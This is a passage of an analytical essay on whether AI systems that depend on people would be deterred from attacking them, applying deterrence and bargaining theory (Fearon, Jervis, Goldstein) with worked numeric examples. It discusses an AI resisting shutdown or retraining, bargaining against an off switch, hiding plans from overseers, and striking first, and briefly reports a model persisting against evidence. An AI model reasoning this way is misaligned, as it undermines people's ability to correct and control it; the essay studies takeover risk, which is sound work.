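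Even a rational AI might doubt a threat to shut it down. Political scientists often model deterrence as a game of chicken, in which each side can cooperate or attack. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare gives both sides 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A side under attack therefore does better by giving in than by fighting back, so a rational opponent has no reason to believe its threat to fight back. Zagare argues that this version of the theory explains peace only by treating the same players as rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. A threat to switch off one misbehaving AI is believable because doing so would do people little harm, but switching off every data center in a country would hurt the people who rely on them, and an AI might expect them to back down.

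Bargaining is a third source of hope. Matthew Barnett expects AIs to prefer compromise to violence, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the general reason. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of the whole should leave both better off than fighting would.

Simon Goldstein, who with Peter Salib proposed legal rights for AIs, applies this model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the resources from fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%.

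This leaves some room for error. If the AI overrated its chance by 21 points, the average error in the November engineering tests, it would value fighting at 0.71 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57. A deal that gave it 58% would still suit everyone. But if people also put their own chance at 55%, they would value fighting at 0.44 and offer the AI at most 56%, which it would refuse. In general, if the AI puts its chance of winning at *a*, people put theirs at *h*, and both expect war to destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, a deal is possible only when

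(*a* + *h*) × (1 − *d*) ≤ 1.

When *d* is at least 0.5, this always holds, because *a* and *h* can't add up to more than 2. So if both sides know that a war would ruin them, a deal is available however overconfident they are about winning. Dependence on people should make *d* very large for an AI, but an AI that wrongly thinks it can run the grid alone also underestimates *d*.

### Reasons that work whatever the AI thinks

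The obstacles that Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues found, such as how many people there are and how widely they are spread, don't depend on what the AI believes. An overconfident AI that wanted to make the planet uninhabitable would still need a few hundred megatons of potent greenhouse gases, by Vermeer's figures in Scientific American. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but an enormous amount to produce in secret.

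Poor judgment may even strengthen this protection, because extinction would have to be deliberate and an erratic AI would struggle to pursue it for long enough. According to the RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable, an attacker might also combine several methods. That would raise the danger, but coordinating them would take even more planning.

However, what people build can weaken the physical obstacles. A chemical industry that runs without workers would make secret production easier, and Vermeer himself thinks someone could plausibly create, perhaps unintentionally, an AI with all the capabilities needed to cause extinction. The physical obstacles also do much less to prevent a smaller catastrophe, such as a long blackout.

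The threat of shutdown influences only an AI that wants to avoid shutdown and estimates the risk well. Shutdown itself works on any AI, rational or not, that people can find and disconnect, though possibly not before the harm is done.

| Reason for optimism | If the AI is overconfident | If it is myopic | If it is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people | Fails once the AI thinks it can manage alone | Works only if the power would fail soon | Does not prevent random acts |
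| Threat of shutdown | Weaker, because the AI expects to escape | Works only if shutdown would follow quickly | Does not prevent random acts |
| Bargaining and trade | Works if its demands stay within what people will accept | Works if payment comes quickly | The AI may break a deal it meant to keep |
| Human numbers and dispersal | Still hold | Still hold | Still hold |
| Difficulty of the attack | Still holds, though the AI may try anyway | Still holds | Greater, because long plans fall apart |

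The table suggests that short-sighted and erratic AIs call for different responses. Developers could reward a short-sighted AI at the end of each task, or make sure that any shutdown came immediately. Better incentives don't help with an erratic AI, so people have to limit what it can reach.

### The pessimistic case relies on rationality too

Many arguments that AI will try to take over start from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most goals give an AI reason to seek power and survival. For example, an AI that only wanted to prove theorems would prove more of them if it had more chips and nobody could switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this claim in 2012 alongside the *orthogonality thesis*, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Goldstein uses instrumental convergence to explain why AIs and people would come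 into conflict.

But an AI with a reason to seek power may not seek it. The AI has to care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful, which is why Heninger saw little danger of a takeover from AIs with short-term goals. It also has to notice that power would help and keep working toward it. Bostrom partly allows for this, noting that an agent may not "have" a goal at all unless the goal is integrated with how it makes decisions. An erratic AI could explain why power would serve its goal and still not act on that reasoning.

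An overconfident AI has the same reasons to want power as one that judges its chances accurately, but it would probably try to take power sooner.

The patient, deceptive AI of many takeover stories needs even more consistency. It has to behave well whenever people might be watching, keep its goal through developers' updates, and recognize the right moment to act. If it had a 0.1% chance each day of giving itself away, it would get through a month undetected 97% of the time, but through two years only about 48% of the time (0.999^730). An AI that overrated its chances of success might act sooner.

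It is inconsistent to answer the dependence argument by saying that an AI may be irrational, and then to fear that the same AI will hide its plans flawlessly for years. But the two worries can apply to different AIs, since early systems might cause disasters by mistake and later ones might be coherent enough to wait. An optimist therefore has to show that both dangers are small. Still, evidence for one danger isn't evidence for the other, and may count against it.

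### Whether capable systems will become coherent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most capable AI systems to pursue their aims ruthlessly. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he imagines sealing AIs in a box and opening it much later to find intellectual progress comparable to that of all human civilization. To make that progress, the AIs would need a way to select good ideas and plans over what would feel to them like centuries. Byrnes argues that this selection must ultimately be based on consequences, and that the human writing today's models learn from would matter less and less until the selection process determined everything the AIs did.

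An imaginary optimist in Byrnes's essay objects that neither people nor today's language models behave like this. Timing also matters, because AIs that could make progress for centuries in a sealed box would not need power-plant workers. Byrnes's argument could be right about those AIs and still leave open how coherent AIs will be while they depend on people, which is the period the dependence argument covers.

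In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objects that the pessimistic case contains a hidden assumption that AIs will focus obsessively on one narrow goal. He thinks real models are psychologically more complicated.

Amodei still worries about irrational AIs. He suggests that an AI might conclude it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players, and so try to exterminate humanity. Or training might give it a personality that people would call paranoid or violent. He says such an AI wouldn't exactly be seeking power, but its behavior could still be coherent and destructive. The dependence argument wouldn't apply to an AI that thought the power stations were part of a game.

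A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replied that single-minded behavior is "a carefully argued conclusion" and not a hidden assumption. The commenter argued that even an AI with several goals could end up spending nearly everything on one of them, if its interest in the others ran out sooner. To see how, give an AI 1,000 units of resources to divide between two goals. Spending *x* on the first is worth 1 − *e*^(−*x*) to it, and spending *y* on the second is worth 1 − 1/(1 + *y*). Both values approach 1, but the first gets there much faster. The AI does best when one more unit would add the same value to either goal:

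*e*^(−*x*) = 1 / (1 + *y*)².

With *x* + *y* = 1,000, this gives *x* ≈ 14 and *y* ≈ 986. The AI cares about both goals but spends almost 99% of its resources on one.

This is a fair answer to the claim that complicated motives would prevent obsessive behavior. But the calculation assumes that the AI has a fixed scale of values and consistently does whatever scores highest on it. Sohl-Dickstein questions that assumption when he suggests that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, so the commenter's argument can't settle the matter.

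The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of coherence. Companies want AIs that can finish long projects, which requires an AI to remember what it is doing and correct its mistakes, but not to have aims of its own that last from one project to the next. Commercial pressure is therefore a strong reason to expect coherence within a task and a weaker reason to expect such lasting aims. Coherence within a task may still be enough for an AI to do a great deal of damage if the task is long.

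### The same dispute in the study of war

Scholars of war have argued for decades about how far to assume rationality. Fearon asks why countries keep fighting destructive wars instead of agreeing on the likely result in advance. He considers three explanations: leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, or they may fight even though they are rational and take all the harm into account. A short-sighted AI resembles the second kind of leader, because the harm falls on copies that run after the period it cares about.

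Fearon's article concentrates on rational leaders, and he finds two main ways they can end up at war. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and can get a better deal by exaggerating, so neither can simply believe what the other says. The second is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it.

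A two-period example shows how a commitment problem can cause a war. Each period has 1 unit of resources to divide, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets both units. War destroys 20% of the resources. People have an 80% chance of winning now but only 20% later, because the AI is getting stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to people. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second, it needs to offer only what fighting would then be worth to them, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to them, less than fighting now, so they attack. The AI would promise them more in the second period to avoid the war, but they have no reason to trust that promise.

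Dependence creates this situation because it is temporary. An AI that needs people has good reason to keep its promises to them, and less reason once it can manage alone. People who foresee this may want to act while they still can, and an AI that expects them to may want to strike first, even if both sides have good judgment. Goldstein adds that an off switch is hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

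War may be unpredictable even between rational adversaries. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

Other scholars give much more weight to mistakes. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, defines misperception to include miscalculating consequences and misjudging how others will react, and concludes that misperception accompanies almost every war. All the participants in the First World War had expected it to be short. In 1941, Japanese leaders believed that the United States would accept defeat in a limited war. Jervis also describes how leaders who see no acceptable settlement and expect their position to get worse may talk themselves into fighting by exaggerating their chance of winning, because they want to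 believe that a way out exists. An AI that expected its developer to retrain it could be in a similar position.

Lebow and Stein make a similar criticism of deterrence in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989). The theory assumes, among other things, that a possible attacker chooses its actions rationally to serve its ends, and they report that studies of real cases contradict its assumptions about attackers. Leaders sometimes calculated as the theory predicts and then did something else. Claude Mythos 5 similarly kept going despite evidence that its target was real.

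Jervis gives two reasons not to blame every war on error. First, a country can rationally fight at poor odds if the alternative looks nearly as bad as defeat. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at only 50%. Second, scholars study wars more than peace, so nobody knows how often countries misjudge each other and stay at peace anyway. Finding mistakes before nearly every war doesn't show that mistakes usually lead to war. The same caution applies to AI incidents, since people investigate the cases that went wrong.

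The comparison with AI is closest where the two sides have trouble judging each other. Goldstein points out that nobody has fought an AI before, that test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and that many people would underestimate an AI because they think of it as a tool. Some of the customs that limit wars between countries might also be missing. Countries at war may spare each other's cities to protect their own, but an AI may have no cities, and its data centers may be in human cities.

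It is much weaker in other respects. No government can copy a rival leader, replay a decision a hundred times and change one piece of evidence each time, as Anthropic did with its models. Developers can also retrain an AI whose judgment is poor. And AIs may not share human biases. Jervis cites experiments in which most people would rather take a 20% chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain, although the gamble costs slightly more on average. The models in the contract experiment were cautious about losses, at least until they had lost a few dollars.

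Theories of war also leave out some of the dangers that matter most here. Goldstein defines war as large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal, and assumes that both sides are largely rational. He calls this a worst-case scenario because war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. An AI that disconnects a substation at random isn't at war with anyone, so no settlement could have prevented the disconnection.

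Nuclear war may be the closest comparison to an attack on people by an AI that can't survive without them, because both sides should expect ruin. Jervis finds it hard to see how a nuclear war could start without misperception. If dependence deters careful AIs in the same way, the attacks that still happen will come disproportionately from AIs that have made a mistake.

### An invented example

The size of this effect depends on numbers that nobody has, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 90% of dangerous AI systems are rational, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The other 10% are flawed, and each has a 5% chance. The average risk per system is

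0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%.

The flawed systems are a tenth of the total but supply 0.5 / 0.59, or about 85%, of the risk.

Everything depends on the 5%. Flawed systems may be too weak to do much harm, and if their chance is also 0.1%, they supply only their share of the total:

| Chance that a flawed system causes a catastrophe | Average risk per system | Share from flawed systems |
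|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.9% | 0.18% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 85% |

Flawed systems account for more of the risk than rational ones whenever their chance of causing harm is above 0.9%, nine times that of the rational systems. They can exceed that threshold by being much less restrained, even if they aren't very capable.

The dependence argument can still be valuable in this example. Suppose that without it, each rational system would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the flawed systems at 5%, the average risk would be 1.4%, so restraint from dependence cuts the average by more than half, to 0.59%. Further restraint would help little, because even if every rational system became perfectly safe, the average would fall only to 0.5%. Halving the chance that a flawed system causes a catastrophe, for example by keeping it away from critical equipment, would lower the average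 from 0.59% to 0.34%.
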